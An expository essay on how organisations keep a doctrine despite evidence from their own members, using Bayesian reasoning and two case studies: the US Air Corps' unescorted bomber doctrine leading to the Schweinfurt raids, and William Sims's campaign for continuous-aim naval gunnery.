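# How organisations hold to a doctrine against evidence from their own members

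## What a doctrine is, and what counts as evidence against it from inside

A doctrine is a belief about what works that an organisation has endorsed and built into its training, equipment, budgets and orders. The word is used mainly for armed forces, which must decide how to fight long before they can find out whether they are right. Other organisations also have to commit to an approach before they know whether it works. OpenAI, for instance, releases its AI systems in steps and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear in use. This approach, which the company calls iterative deployment, also rests on a belief about what works.

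Organisations sometimes keep a doctrine after their own members have found evidence against it. They are often right to do so, because the evidence may be weak and changing the doctrine may be disruptive. Hardening, by contrast, occurs when those in charge give evidence against a doctrine less weight than its quality warranted based on what was known at the time, or refuse an easy test that could count against it. To tell hardening from reasonable caution, it helps to start with what doctrines are for.

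### Why organisations need doctrine

Soldiers and scholars have never agreed on one definition of doctrine, as the historian Albert Palazzo (2008) remarks in *From Moltke to Bin Laden*. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine Development* (2019), a guide for writers of the alliance's manuals, officially defines it as "fundamental principles by which the military forces guide their actions in support of objectives". Doctrine in this sense is "authoritative but requires judgement in application", so an officer may depart from it with good reason.

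The military theorist Harald Høiback prefers to define doctrine as "institutionalized beliefs about what works in war and military operations" (quoted in Sjøgren, 2023, *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine*). Calling doctrine "principles" tends to obscure the fact that it can be wrong. Høiback also distinguishes between doctrine as a tool of command, of education and of change. Commanders use it to coordinate many units without ordering every move. Instructors use it to give officers a common way of thinking. Leaders who want to reform an organisation write a new doctrine and build the reform around it. Evidence against the doctrine creates a different problem for each use. It may disrupt coordination, require instructors to correct what they have taught, or be seen by reformers as opposition to the reform.

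The oldest argument for doctrine is that commanders need it as a tool of command. Knox (1915), a US Navy officer, set out this argument in *The Role of Doctrine in Naval Warfare*. A fleet commander cannot see everything, and signals are slow or fail, so his subordinates have to make immediate decisions on their own, and those decisions have to fit together. At the battle of Tsushima in 1905, the Russian admiral had trouble with his signals and could not order his second division to form column on the first. The division's commander did not do it on his own, though Knox thought he plainly needed to. Officers who share a doctrine can work out what their commander would want and what their colleagues will do. The same reasoning lies behind mission command, which in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) means centralised intent and decentralised execution.

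Knox also wrote that if officers come to differ during exercises, they must submerge their own beliefs wherever these conflict with "the reasoned and matured conclusions of the majority". He took the removal of a prominent German general, who would not or could not keep to the common doctrine, as a further sign that one was needed. Submerging disagreement is sound advice on the night before a battle, but in a peacetime exercise it may suppress the only evidence available.

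Crews can follow a tentative doctrine to the letter while their officers go on looking for faults in it. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, Knox had codified a "tentative doctrine" for a destroyer flotilla in 1914. Some organisations may not need a doctrine at all. Palazzo argues that the British Army fought the First World War without one, relying on what he calls an institutional ethos, and still adapted. That is only one army, but it is evidence that the alternative to doctrine need not be confusion.

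### Theory, policy and habit

A theory is a claim about how things work, and nobody has to act on it. NATO tries to keep theory and doctrine separate by requiring its staff to validate an operational concept (a proposed solution to a military problem) through experiment before they consider writing doctrine for it. A commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute criticises a joint doctrine publication for including material on future war from such a concept, and argues that only the validated parts belong there.

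One theory can also yield several doctrines. Knox pointed out that the German and French armies both started from a close study of Napoleon. The Germans settled on envelopment, advancing on a wide front to attack both enemy flanks, while the French chose to hold troops back until the commander-in-chief knew enough to strike a single point. A bad result in a French exercise would have counted against the French doctrine, but not against the principles that both armies claimed to follow.

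Policy lays down what an organisation will and will not do, whereas doctrine concerns method. In *Technology and Military Doctrine*, Holley (2004), a historian and US Air Force general, makes the same distinction between strategy, which is about what to do, and doctrine, which is about how to do it. The belief that minefields will keep an enemy off an island's beaches can be false, while a government's decision to defend the island is a choice, which may be foolish but cannot be false.

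Doctrine is hard to separate from habit. Sjøgren, a Danish army major, followed the headquarters of a multinational NATO division through a year's training and never recorded a staff officer consulting written doctrine. The officers worked from standing procedures and experience. The British Army's primer describes doctrine broadly enough to include such unwritten practice, as "not just what is taught, or what is published, but what is believed". A habit becomes doctrine when somebody with authority teaches it, buys equipment for it or orders people to follow it. An army's training and budgets are therefore as good a guide to its doctrine as its manuals.

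### Evidence from within

Evidence from inside consists of observations, tests or analyses that an organisation's own members make. Defeats, accidents and outside criticism are also evidence, and sometimes stronger evidence, but defeats and accidents do great harm, and outside critics are easy to ignore.

Holley was a sergeant teaching aerial gunnery in the US Army Air Forces early in 1943 when operations analysts showed that what he and his fellow instructors were teaching was faulty. He concluded that the whole system for developing doctrine was flawed, and he spent much of his career on the problem. He argued that the staff officers who revise doctrine depend on detailed reports from the units, and that in a large service tens of thousands of people may contribute to them.

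NATO has a formal process for such reports. Members submit lessons from operations and exercises to a database, staff ask others whether they have had the same problem, and the alliance reviews its joint manuals on a five-year cycle.

Armies seldom fight, so most of their evidence about doctrine comes from exercises, which can test it poorly. One general told Sjøgren that a tank commander must be ready to attack through a forest in single file if the situation required it. Sjøgren asked whether the general had ever seen anyone order this. The general had not, because exercises follow scripts with fixed training objectives and leave no room for it. After the division's exercise, the staff entered each lesson on one line of a table with at least one corrective action, a format that suits a problem like a missing radio frequency better than a doubt about the doctrine.

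Much of what members find comes from trials, games or side projects that nobody designed as formal tests. These exploratory results are suggestive but not conclusive, and people in charge easily slip into treating them as worthless. Basic probability theory shows that this is a mistake.

### How much a result should count

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far evidence should move a belief. In odds form it reads:

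**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

An imaginary army's doctrine is that supply convoys lose fewer lorries driving at night without lights than driving by day. Its staff put the odds that this is true at 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. One transport company, on its own initiative, alternates day and night runs for a month and loses more lorries at night. Luck can affect a single month's losses, so in this example such a result would occur 20 per cent of the time if the doctrine were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 /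 0.8, or 1/4, so the new odds are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69 per cent.

The doctrine is still more likely right than wrong, and the staff may do well to keep it for now, but they should be much less sure of it and should want another trial. If a second company on a different road independently gets equally strong evidence against the doctrine, the odds that it is right drop to about 0.56 to 1, or 36 per cent, even though neither trial is conclusive on its own.

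When an organisation resists evidence it already has, the error lies in the likelihood ratio. Suppose the staff blame the first company's losses on tired drivers, and put the chance of such a month at 70 per cent if the doctrine is true and 80 per cent if it is false. The ratio is then 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875, and their confidence in the doctrine falls only from 90 per cent to 89. If they explained away ten such reports in the same way, their confidence would end at about 70 per cent, roughly where a fair reading of the first report would have put it.

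The drivers' tiredness is an auxiliary explanation, an added assumption that lets a doctrine survive a result that would otherwise count against it. It may also be true. The staff have good reason to mark the result down if the duty rosters show that the drivers had been awake for thirty hours, but not if nobody checked the rosters. If the company offers to repeat the runs with rested drivers at little cost and the staff refuse, that refusal is also hardening, even though it leaves no new result to misjudge.

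Staff can, however, hold a high prior without hardening. If years of good records had put them at 99 to 1, they should be at about 25 to 1 after the same month, and would be right to carry on. The quality of those records matters, though. A scripted exercise in which the night convoy always gets through has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the result is the same whether the doctrine is true or false, so even a hundred such exercises should not raise anyone's confidence. Uneventful experience can mislead in a similar way, as when people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalisation of deviance.

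Real headquarters seldom write such numbers down, and historians can rarely reconstruct them. But historians can often find out whether the staff held evidence for the doctrine to the same standard as evidence against it.

### Four conditions for hardening

A case counts as hardening only if all of these hold:

1. The claim was testable, meaning that some possible result would have counted against it.
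2. Members of the organisation held evidence against it.
3. Those in charge received that evidence.
4. Those in charge gave it less weight than its quality then warranted.

Sometimes members ask for a test that would take little time or money, and those in charge refuse. The evidence against the doctrine is then the reasons for doubt that the members gave when they asked. The strength of their request depends on how little the test would have required and how much difference its result could have made.

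The convoy army can fall short at any of these points. Suppose its manual says only to move convoys "with due regard to concealment". Any level of losses is compatible with that advice, so it is too vague for anyone to hold to it against evidence. Sjøgren saw something similar when officers were arguing over how a brigade should follow a leading unit and take over its task. One of them removed the map and drew the principle on a whiteboard, where no fact about the terrain could contradict it. A colleague objected that the real problem was a dense wood with blocked roads, but the first officer thought that agreement on the principle was enough to move on.

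Suppose instead that the manual is definite, but the army has only ever sent convoys by night, so it has no daytime losses for comparison. The doctrine may be wrong, and the army's members have no evidence of it.

If the transport company carries out its trial but the company commander leaves the log in a drawer, the failure is in reporting, and that is what needs fixing. But if headquarters staff had let it be known that such logs were unwelcome, they kept themselves uninformed, which is close to refusing a test.

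In the last version, staff at headquarters read the log and compare it with 400 runs on other roads. They find that night losses were lower on nearly all of them, and that the company's road was flood-damaged during several of its night runs. They keep the doctrine and write back with their reasons. They have weighed the evidence and rejected it fairly, even if the company later turns out to have been right.

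Whether a doctrine has hardened does not depend on the outcome of following it. Palazzo's example of a bad doctrine is the French army's in 1940. The army had prepared for slow, tightly controlled battles dominated by artillery, and it lost to a German army trained for mobility. The defeat is strong evidence that the doctrine was wrong, but on its own it is not evidence that the doctrine had hardened. To judge that, we would need to know what French officers had found and reported before May 1940, and what their superiors did with those reports.

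The hardest point to establish is usually whether those in charge underweighted the evidence, because this requires judging how good the evidence was. Sometimes the rule they applied shows that they did. Sjøgren describes a type of officer, the "doctrinal rationalist", who weighs new knowledge against the existing doctrine and accepts it only if it fits. An officer who follows this rule rejects contrary findings however strong they are.

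Three kinds of behaviour make organisations rigid about a doctrine. An organisation may treat an untested theory as settled, and train and buy equipment based on it. Senior people may discount a finding because someone junior brought it, although the finder's rank seldom affects how probable the result was. The organisation may also resist exploratory results by refusing to run the trial, rerunning it until it succeeds, or explaining each failure without checking the explanation.

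## Treating a theory as settled before it is tested

In the 1930s American airmen developed a theory that bombing factories could win a war. They taught it to their officers and ordered aircraft to suit it before any air force had tried it on anything like the scale they had in mind. They did most of this thinking at the Air Corps Tactical School, which moved from Virginia to Maxwell Field, Alabama, in 1931. The school trained officers for the Air Corps, which was still a branch of the Army, and also developed the Corps's doctrine, although it had no formal charter to do so.

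Greer (1955), in *The Development of Air Doctrine in the Army Air Arm 1917-1941*, traced the theory through Air Force records and interviews with officers who had shaped it. It comes down to five premises:

1. A modern economy has a few vital points, and destroying them brings the rest to a halt.
2. Bombers can find those points and hit them from high altitude in daylight.
3. Bombers massed in formation can fight off enemy fighters without an escort.
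4. The attackers' losses will be low enough to bear.
5. The damage will decide the war.

The doctrine needed all five premises to be true. An officer who gave each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should have given the doctrine only about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). A chain of plausible steps can be much more doubtful than any single step, so it matters which premises the airmen had tested.

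### What the airmen had tested

The idea of vital points came from anecdotes and desk research. Donald Wilson, one of the instructors, had once noticed that a railway could stop for lack of a single lubricating ingredient. His colleagues Robert Webster and Muir Fairchild studied American industry, because data on other countries were hard to get and the school had no money for economists. They assumed that Germany or Japan would be much the same.

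Their favourite example came by accident. The Air Corps was so short of propellers that it flew new aircraft to their destinations, took off the propellers and sent them back to the factories for the next aircraft. The propeller maker was short of one specialised spring because the only plant that made it, in Pittsburgh, had flooded. Haywood Hansell, another instructor, recalled this as the pattern for choosing targets. The flood was good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but much weaker evidence that an enemy's production would stay stopped, since a government at war can draw on stocks, redesign a part or move the work elsewhere. In April 1938 the school's commandant was still asking the Army Industrial College how much electric power the north-east would have to lose before war production broke down, although instructors had been teaching attacks on such systems for at least three years.

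Bombing accuracy had been tested to some extent. Air Corps observers watched demonstrations of the Norden bombsight in October 1931 and liked what they saw, and the Army placed a large order in 1933. Such a trial can show that a crew will hit a visible target when nobody is shooting, but not much about the effects of cloud, anti-aircraft fire or fighters. Ira Eaker, who spent a year at the school and later led American bombers in Europe, said after the war that he had worried about the effect of fighters on his crews' aim and would have preferred to bomb somewhat larger areas.

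Bombers had to fly in daylight to hit their targets accurately, which exposed them to fighters, so much depended on whether a formation could defend itself. In 1930 the school taught that bombers facing enemy fighters would need an escort. Then the fast B-9 and B-10 bombers appeared, followed in 1935 by the prototype of the four-engined B-17, and within a few years many instructors had changed their minds. They had good evidence of the new bombers' speed but almost none about their guns. The expectation of bearable losses had little support apart from faith in the unescorted bomber, which Hansell later admitted rested "more on hope than fact". He also admitted that the bombers of the time had no power-driven turrets, no heavy .50-calibre guns for defence and no accurate gunners.

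Nobody could test in peacetime whether bombing would make a country give in. In *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*, Biddle (2002) argues that British and American airmen relied on evidence from the First World War, which they interpreted with little rigour and in line with what they already expected. When the Spanish Civil War supplied new evidence in the late 1930s, they largely set aside whatever did not fit, arguing that it was not a war between major powers. That objection has some merit, but they should have applied it equally to the Spanish evidence that supported their views.

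### Chennault and the exercises of 1933

Captain Claire Chennault taught fighter tactics at the school for five years. Peter Faber, an Air Force colonel who studied Chennault's career, found his beliefs about bombing "indistinguishable" from those of a typical bombing enthusiast of the period, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But Chennault disagreed with his colleagues about whether fighters could stop bombers, and so about whether bombers needed fighter escorts.

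Chennault saw interception mainly as a problem of information. Fighters cannot patrol all day, and fighters on the ground cannot climb in time if the first warning comes when the bombers are nearly overhead. Observers must therefore be stationed far from the target and report continuously, by telephone where possible, to a control centre where one commander directs the pilots by radio. If bombers fly at 200 miles an hour and fighters need 15 minutes from the first report to reach them, the observers must be at least 50 miles beyond the place where the two are to meet. Chennault noted in 1933 that Britain and Germany already had effective warning systems and that the United States had made no progress towards one.

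Air Corps exercises seemed to show that fighters could not stop bombers. After one at Wright Field in 1931, the official umpire concluded, by Chennault's account, that fighters could not intercept modern bombers and were not worth developing. In 1933 Lieutenant Colonel Henry Arnold, who would command the Army's air forces in the Second World War, pitted P-26 fighters against the new B-12 bomber on the Pacific coast. He reported that existing fighters were inadequate by day and of no value against camouflaged bombers at night, but added that further tests should verify this before anyone accepted it.

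Colonel Oscar Westover, who commanded the Army's provisional striking force of combat aircraft, drew largely on such reports. He dropped Arnold's caution and turned an exploratory result into a general claim about what fighters could ever do. He concluded that existing fighters were too slow to be useful, and doubted that pilots could safely fly fighters fast enough to catch the bombers. He thought bombers in formation had enough firepower to complete their missions without support, and that high-performance bombers and good observation aircraft were all the country needed for its air defence.

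Air Corps headquarters sent Arnold's report to the school for comment, and Chennault replied with eight pages of line-by-line criticism. He wrote that the P-26 was inferior to the latest foreign fighters, while the B-12 was the finest bomber in the world. He also objected to how the exercise had simulated the ground warning system and to the tactics imposed on the fighters. He thought the useful lesson was that fighters needed better warning, more training in interception and a faster single-seat aircraft.

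An exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in May 1933 tested Chennault's warning system. Bressette, in the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, describes a net of observation posts that identified incoming bombers and directed fighters to them. According to Rector (2018), in *Rediscovering Fort Knox*, the attackers flew new bombers from Dayton, Ohio, while the defenders had older and much slower biplanes. The defenders still intercepted them. Chennault concluded that fighters could catch bombers if they had timely information and enough depth of territory, and that bombers flying deep into enemy country would need an escort to prevent heavy losses or outright failure.

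Arnold's exercise was poor evidence for the general claim that fighters cannot stop bombers. A slow fighter with bad warning would fail against a fast bomber whether or not a better fighter with good warning would succeed, so the result was almost as likely if the claim was false as if it was true. The Fort Knox result was more informative because obsolete biplanes made successful interceptions, which would be surprising if speed were the deciding factor but not if warning were.

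But the Fort Knox exercise was also limited as evidence. Chennault was judging his own scheme, and the defenders probably knew which way to look because the attackers were based at Dayton. Nobody fired live ammunition, so the exercise showed that fighters could reach bombers but not what would happen next. Chennault's conclusion about escorts also assumed that the fighters would then shoot many of the bombers down. Instructors who trusted the bombers' guns assumed the opposite, with no better evidence.

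A fair reader in 1933 should therefore have accepted that interception was possible and treated the bomber's ability to defend itself as an open question. Arnold and the other leading bomber advocates, who then controlled the Air Corps, did neither, and Greer found that they ignored Chennault.

The school accepted five years later that interception could work. In October 1938 an Air Corps exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, with civilians manning most of the observation posts, persuaded most of those who watched that a warning net would work. The school's 1939 text on fighters followed Chennault's scheme closely. German observers with telephones could presumably guide fighters to American bombers in the same way, and some instructors also taught that escorts might be imperative in clear daylight. Yet in May 1939 the Air Corps Board, which studied such questions for the service, still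 held that the bomber's speed reduced its need for an escort.

### Schweinfurt

The doctrine was tested in the war at Schweinfurt, a Bavarian town that made most of Germany's ball bearings. It was the sort of target the school had in mind. Hansell remembered that Fairchild's research had suggested a small group of factories might make the ball bearings for many industries. The National WWII Museum, in *“Black Thursday” October 14, 1943*, explains that planners expected the loss of the bearings to have a cascading effect on the German war effort.

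Eaker was still confident in October 1942. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as holding that a large force of day bombers could attack anywhere in Germany without fighter cover and "without excessive losses". On 17 August 1943 the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, sent one group of B-17s to Regensburg and another to Schweinfurt. On 14 October it went back to Schweinfurt. The magazine gives these figures for the B-17s:

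| Target | Sent | Crossed the coast | Lost | Lost, as share of those that crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regensburg, 17 August | 146 | 139 | 24 | 17% |
| Schweinfurt, 17 August | 230 | 222 | 36 | 16% |
| Schweinfurt, 14 October | 317 | 291 | 60 | 21% |

The museum puts the August losses at 20 per cent, but the aircraft counts give a figure closer to 17 per cent. The October figure understates the damage, because it omits bombers that returned but could not be repaired. The Air University History Office's *‘Black Thursday’* (2018) records 17 of these. Including them brings the total to 77 of 291 aircraft, or 26 per cent, in an afternoon. A force that loses a fifth of its aircraft on each raid has about half of them left after three raids without replacements.

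In August, the planners had meant the two attacks to divide the German defences, but fog held the Schweinfurt group on the ground for three hours. German fighters had time to attack the first group, land, refuel, rearm and attack the second, according to Fairchild Air Force Base. This explanation was true, and a believer in the unescorted bomber could reasonably have blamed the August losses on the fog and not on the doctrine. In October both attacking divisions went to Schweinfurt, and a higher proportion of the bombers was lost.

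Most of the bombers did reach their targets, as the instructors had always said they would. Chennault had allowed for this in his textbook, where he wrote that fighters might do best to attack bombers after they had dropped their bombs, since heavy enough losses could prevent a second raid. By late 1943, Biddle writes, German defences had all but grounded the combined British and American bomber offensive.

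The P-51 Mustang, a single-seat fighter that could accompany the bombers to their most distant targets, became available in December 1943. Its effect on the air offensive is hard to isolate, because Biddle credits tactical changes with rescuing the offensive, and the numbers and capabilities of the bombers also rose sharply in 1944. But the Mustang showed that a single-seat escort could have the range of a heavy bomber, which few at the school had been able to imagine.

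Some of the other premises held up better than others. Crews hit small targets less reliably than the instructors had hoped, and the Americans moved towards heavier and less discriminate bombing. Biddle judges that modern economies and societies proved surprisingly robust. Historians still argue about how much the bombing contributed to victory.

### Which beliefs were reasonable

The instructors have a respectable defence. In 1935 the newest bombers were about as fast as the fighters meant to catch them. Radar was not available to the instructors, and Hansell said that if they had known of it, the American doctrine of deep daylight bombing "would surely not have evolved". Engineers commonly believed that a fighter carrying enough fuel to stay with a bomber would be too heavy to fight. Money was short, and the airmen thought it logical to spend it on the aircraft that mattered most. In November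 1933 the school even announced that it would keep recommending the development of an escort fighter.

Berry, an Air Force officer, defends the school's results in *Strategic Bombardment*, counting its doctrine, its targeting theory and the B-17 together as keys to success in the war. Without them the United States might have had no heavy bombers to escort. This supports the value of preparing for strategic bombing, but it does not strengthen the case for sending bombers without escorts.

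The speed argument was sound when the instructors adopted it, but it soon went out of date. The P-26 fighter had a top speed of 235 miles an hour, but by the end of 1936 the Air Corps had obtained the P-35 and P-36, which could reach around 300. That year Major Clayton Bissell, a former fighter instructor, argued that fighters could not neutralise bombers without a speed advantage of 40 to 50 per cent. Two years later General Frank Andrews, who commanded the Army's air striking force, told students at the Army War College that bombers had proved "time and again" that they could fight through to the target. Bombers had done so only in peacetime exercises, which could not show whether a formation would survive real gunfire.

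Radar is a weaker excuse than Hansell suggested. It made interception far easier, but the observers at Fort Knox and Fort Bragg had managed without it, and Chennault's scheme needed only people, telephones and a radio transmitter.

In 1933 it was reasonable to believe that a long-range escort was infeasible, but the case for that belief weakened quickly. The P-26 had a range of 360 miles, while the fighters of 1936 had a range of about 1,000, enough on paper to fly the 400 miles from eastern England to Schweinfurt and back with little fuel left for fighting. More importantly, the instructors drew the wrong conclusion from infeasibility. If bombers needed an escort and nobody could build one, the natural inference was that deep daylight raids might not work. Greer writes that the consensus at the school was that bombers should have escorts, that none would have the range, and that the bombers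 therefore must, and if necessary could, go alone. The plan required them to go alone, but nothing had shown that they could.

The premises differ in how well they meet the four conditions for hardening. The belief in the self-defending bomber meets them all. It was testable, and the school's own teaching allowed for night attacks if enemy fighters made daylight ones prohibitive. Chennault had evidence against it, and his superiors received his criticism but gave it less weight than they gave an exercise with worse flaws. His evidence was too limited to justify abandoning the bomber, but it easily justified a proper trial of formation gunnery and a serious effort to build an escort. The same judgement applies to the expectation of bearable losses, which depended on this belief.

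The beliefs about vital points and about victory were mostly assumptions that nobody inside had yet contradicted. The school was wrong to teach them with more confidence than they deserved, but it had little internal evidence to resist. The belief in accurate daylight bombing falls somewhere between an uncontradicted assumption and a doctrine held against internal evidence. It was supported by a working bombsight and actual demonstrations, and was a reasonable working hypothesis for clear weather and light opposition.

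### Why the theory set so early

Yancy (2012), in *From Methodical Battle to Shock and Awe*, treats unescorted daylight bombing as a concept that leaders mistook for doctrine. Following Holley, he defines a concept as a way of acting that may bring the desired result, and doctrine as one that probably will. Without much new evidence, the Air Corps went from believing that unescorted bombing might work to believing that it probably would, and its institutional interests help explain why.

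Airmen wanted their own service. Most senior officers agreed with General Pershing, the American commander in the First World War, that an air force acting independently could not win a war, and the Army expected the school to teach support for ground troops, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tactical School* (2003) recounts. The Navy was also a rival, and in 1927 it proposed to acquire its own shore-based aircraft for attacking ships, according to *Rise of the Air Corps*. Airmen had a much stronger claim to independence if air power could defeat a country by itself than if it only helped armies and navies.

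The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces in general lean towards offensive doctrines partly because these promise them more resources and autonomy. Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), found that similar interests influenced the war plans of 1914. In Biddle's account, the desire for autonomy strongly influenced the airmen, but she thinks such interests usually bias people's judgement without their noticing and less often lead them to misrepresent things deliberately.

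The Air Corps used theory as advocacy. In May 1933 its chief, Benjamin Foulois, sent a congressional committee thirty copies of a translated work by Giulio Douhet, the Italian general who held that nothing could stop the bomber. Eaker recalled that most Air Corps officers valued Douhet for publicity and as an authority to quote, while he thought the doctrine extreme. Officers who have told Congress that bombers will decide the next war will find it awkward to report that the bombers may not survive their missions.

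Still, the desire for independence explains the attraction of a decisive mission better than it explains the neglect of escorts. Strategic bombing with escorts would also have supported the case for independence, and Greer thinks the school would probably have taught this if it had known about radar. Competition for money explains the neglect better. In June 1939 Wilson, by then director of the school's department of air tactics, argued that building escort fighters would mean a corresponding loss of bombers. Chennault had an interest too, since he had his own branch to promote. Motives like these are a reason to check people's evidence, but they don't show whether that evidence is sound.

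Teaching also helped to settle the theory before it was tested. Instructors set problems that required a plan of attack, using American targets because they lacked data on foreign ones, and they ignored the limited range of existing aircraft. This freed them to think ahead, but it also removed most of the facts that could have contradicted the theory. In December 1935 Webster complained to his director that the course dwelt on grand principles and should spend more time on what the existing air force could do, but the department kept it theoretical. Lieutenant Kenneth Walker, who taught bombardment, told students that airmen of all nations agreed that a determined air attack was "most difficult, if not impossible to stop". Their agreement was weak evidence, because they shared the same hopes and had no more experience of the matter than he did.

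The school's zeal can be exaggerated. Air Force Magazine (2002) reports that half the curriculum did not concern aviation, and that in 1935 only 89 of 494 class periods, or 18 per cent, went to the courses on air force employment and bombardment. But a few people in the right jobs can spread a doctrine. Several instructors moved to the air staff in Washington, and in August 1941 they wrote the plan for an air war against Germany (AWPD-1). *The Strategic Triangle*, on the site From Balloons to Drones, traces Fairchild's assumptions about efficient destruction and paralysis into that plan.

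Procurement then made the theory expensive to revise. Westover, who had declared existing fighters useless in 1933, became Chief of the Air Corps and advised the Secretary of War that the Army mainly needed long-range bombers. To win approval for the B-17, the Air Corps presented it chiefly as an aircraft for finding and attacking ships at sea, where it would meet few fighters. Its designers relied more on speed, range and altitude than on guns to protect it. The early models had no tail guns, which the aircraft designer Alexander de Seversky criticised, and the Air Corps had to modify the aircraft for combat over Europe.

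The planners of 1941 asked for 7,097 of the larger bombers and 3,775 fighters, plus 3,740 bombers of still longer range that nobody had yet built, according to the transcription in *Victory Plan (Part B)*. They also called for an escort to be developed immediately, which Hansell thought was the first official recognition that bombers needed one. They had in mind a large aircraft with several crew members, the type that Chennault had argued in 1933 would be too heavy and slow to intercept bombers. The Mustang reached the bomber force 28 months after they wrote the plan, and two months after the second Schweinfurt raid.

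## Discounting evidence because of who brings it

Chennault was a captain when he criticised a lieutenant colonel's exercise, and his rank may have made him easier to ignore, but it is hard to be sure because his evidence was also open to dispute. A generation earlier, a US Navy lieutenant made a claim that was much harder to dispute honestly. From 1900 he reported that a new way of aiming guns made ships hit far more often, and a captain could have checked this with one ship in a few months.

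The lieutenant was William Sims. The historian Elting Morison (1950), who had already written Sims's biography, told the story in an essay on how organisations respond to new methods.

### Aiming from a rolling ship

A ship's gun moves constantly with the ship. Until 1898 a gun pointer, the sailor who aimed and fired, estimated the range, raised the barrel to the matching angle with a small wheel, and waited. When the ship's roll carried his sights across the target, he pressed the firing button. He could therefore fire no faster than the ship rolled. He also had to decide to fire slightly before the sights reached the target, to allow for his reaction time, which differed from man to man. Some guns had telescopic sights, but pointers rarely used them because the telescope recoiled with the barrel and hit them in the eye.

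Captain Percy Scott of the Royal Navy found a better way to aim guns at sea in 1898, while watching target practice aboard HMS Scylla on a rough day. Most of his crews were shooting badly, but one pointer did noticeably better because he was turning his elevating wheel back and forth, without realising it, and partly cancelling the roll. Scott set out to teach every pointer to do this on purpose. He changed the gear ratio so that a pointer could raise and lower the barrel quickly, and mounted the telescope on a sleeve so that the barrel could recoil through it. For daily practice he fitted a small-calibre rifle inside the gun and hung a small target at the muzzle, with a crank to move the target up and down. A pointer who could hold his sights on the target throughout the roll could fire as soon as his crew had reloaded. Within a year the Scylla was setting gunnery records.

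Sims met Scott in 1900 on the China Station, where Scott, now in HMS Terrible, was repeating his success. With Scott's help, Sims modified the gear on his own ship, and after a few months' training his crews made remarkable scores too. Over two years he sent 13 official reports to Washington. They gave the scores of Scott's ships and his own, described the mechanism and the training, and explained why American equipment would need changes. The elevating gear was often too slow to follow a target, and the few telescopes had cross-wires thick enough to hide it.

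The old method was a doctrine, since the Navy trained its gun pointers in it and built its guns for it. Many of Sims's reports went to the Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the gear he was criticising. The bureau was the owning office, the part of an organisation that created a doctrine or device and is responsible for it.

### Silence, rebuttal and personal attack

Morison divides Washington's response into three stages, the first of which was silence. Officials did not believe the figures, so they filed the reports and forgot them. Their disbelief was reasonable at first, because the claims were enormous and came from one lieutenant 8,000 miles away, and the Navy had just beaten Spain with the old method. But the claims were easy to check, so officials who doubted them had good reason to check them, and nobody did.

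Sims then made his language shocking, so that the reports would be "dangerous documents to leave neglected in the files", and sent copies to other officers in the fleet. Once those officers were talking about his claims, the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance had to answer. He argued that American equipment was as good as British, and that any fault must therefore lie with the pointers, whom the ships' officers were responsible for training. He also argued that continuous aim was impossible.

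American equipment did match the standard British equipment, but Scott had modified his. Blaming the pointers was an auxiliary explanation that was convenient for the bureau because it shifted responsibility to the ships' officers, who could not train men in a method that their equipment did not allow.

The claim that this was impossible rested on a trial at the Washington Navy Yard, where five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move the barrel fast enough to compensate for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the gun stood on solid ground. By Newton's first law, a heavy barrel resists any change in its motion, so on land the men had to start it swinging, stop it and swing it back. At sea, the deck tilts while inertia tends to keep the barrel pointing the same way, so the pointer mainly has to turn the gear fast enough to let the ship move around the barrel.

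The five men were therefore about as likely to fail at the yard whether or not one man could succeed at sea, so the result should have changed nobody's mind. Crews on Scott's ships and on some American ones were already doing what the bureau had declared impossible.

Anyone who trusted the yard trial had to conclude that the scores from China were wrong, and then to wonder about the man reporting them. That may help explain why officials moved from rebutting Sims to attacking him personally. They wrote on his reports that other officers were just as loyal and far less difficult. They called him a crack-brained egotist and a deliberate falsifier of evidence. Sims had done much to provoke them, and was telling friends that he wanted scalps. Morison thinks Sims made it hard for self-respecting men to give way without looking weak or wrong.

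### How Sims won, and who helped him

Theodore Roosevelt became President in September 1901, and Sims wrote to him directly, which was highly unusual. Late in 1902 Roosevelt brought him home to be Inspector of Target Practice.

Morison puts the general gain in accuracy that followed at about 3,000 per cent in six years. For the war with Spain in 1898, he counts 121 hits from 9,500 shots, or 1.3 per cent. He reports that in 1899 five ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and scored two hits between them. Six years later, a single gunner at the same range hit a target of 75 by 25 feet 15 times in one minute, and half of those shots landed in a bull's-eye 50 inches square.

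The comparison exaggerates the new method's advantage, because it sets the average of five ships against one gunner who was presumably among the best. Destroyer History Foundation's *RAdm. William S. Sims* makes a much smaller claim, crediting him with doubling the speed of hitting and raising the general effectiveness of fire by 500 per cent. Some officers at the time thought even these gains were artificial. *Training Ranges and Long Range Firing*, an article of 1904, reports critics who called the new practice "trick shooting" because ships fired at a stationary target from close range along a line of buoys. They were right that battle would be harder, but the crews of 1899 had also fired at a hulk from 1,600 yards and nearly always missed.

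Morison concluded that only a force from outside the Navy could break the deadlock. But according to Hone (2013), in *A WWI Naval Officer's Story*, naval officers gave Sims a good deal of help. Rear Admiral George Remey, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, made sure that Sims's papers reached the Navy Department. Roosevelt already knew Sims's work because, as Assistant Secretary of the Navy, he had valued Sims's intelligence reports from Paris. Rear Admiral Henry Taylor, who headed the Bureau of Navigation, arranged Sims's appointment. Hone criticises Morison's biography for concentrating on Sims and neglecting his contemporaries, especially the inventor Bradley Fiske, who in 1892 had put a telescopic sight aboard a ship and sketched the idea of continuous aim.

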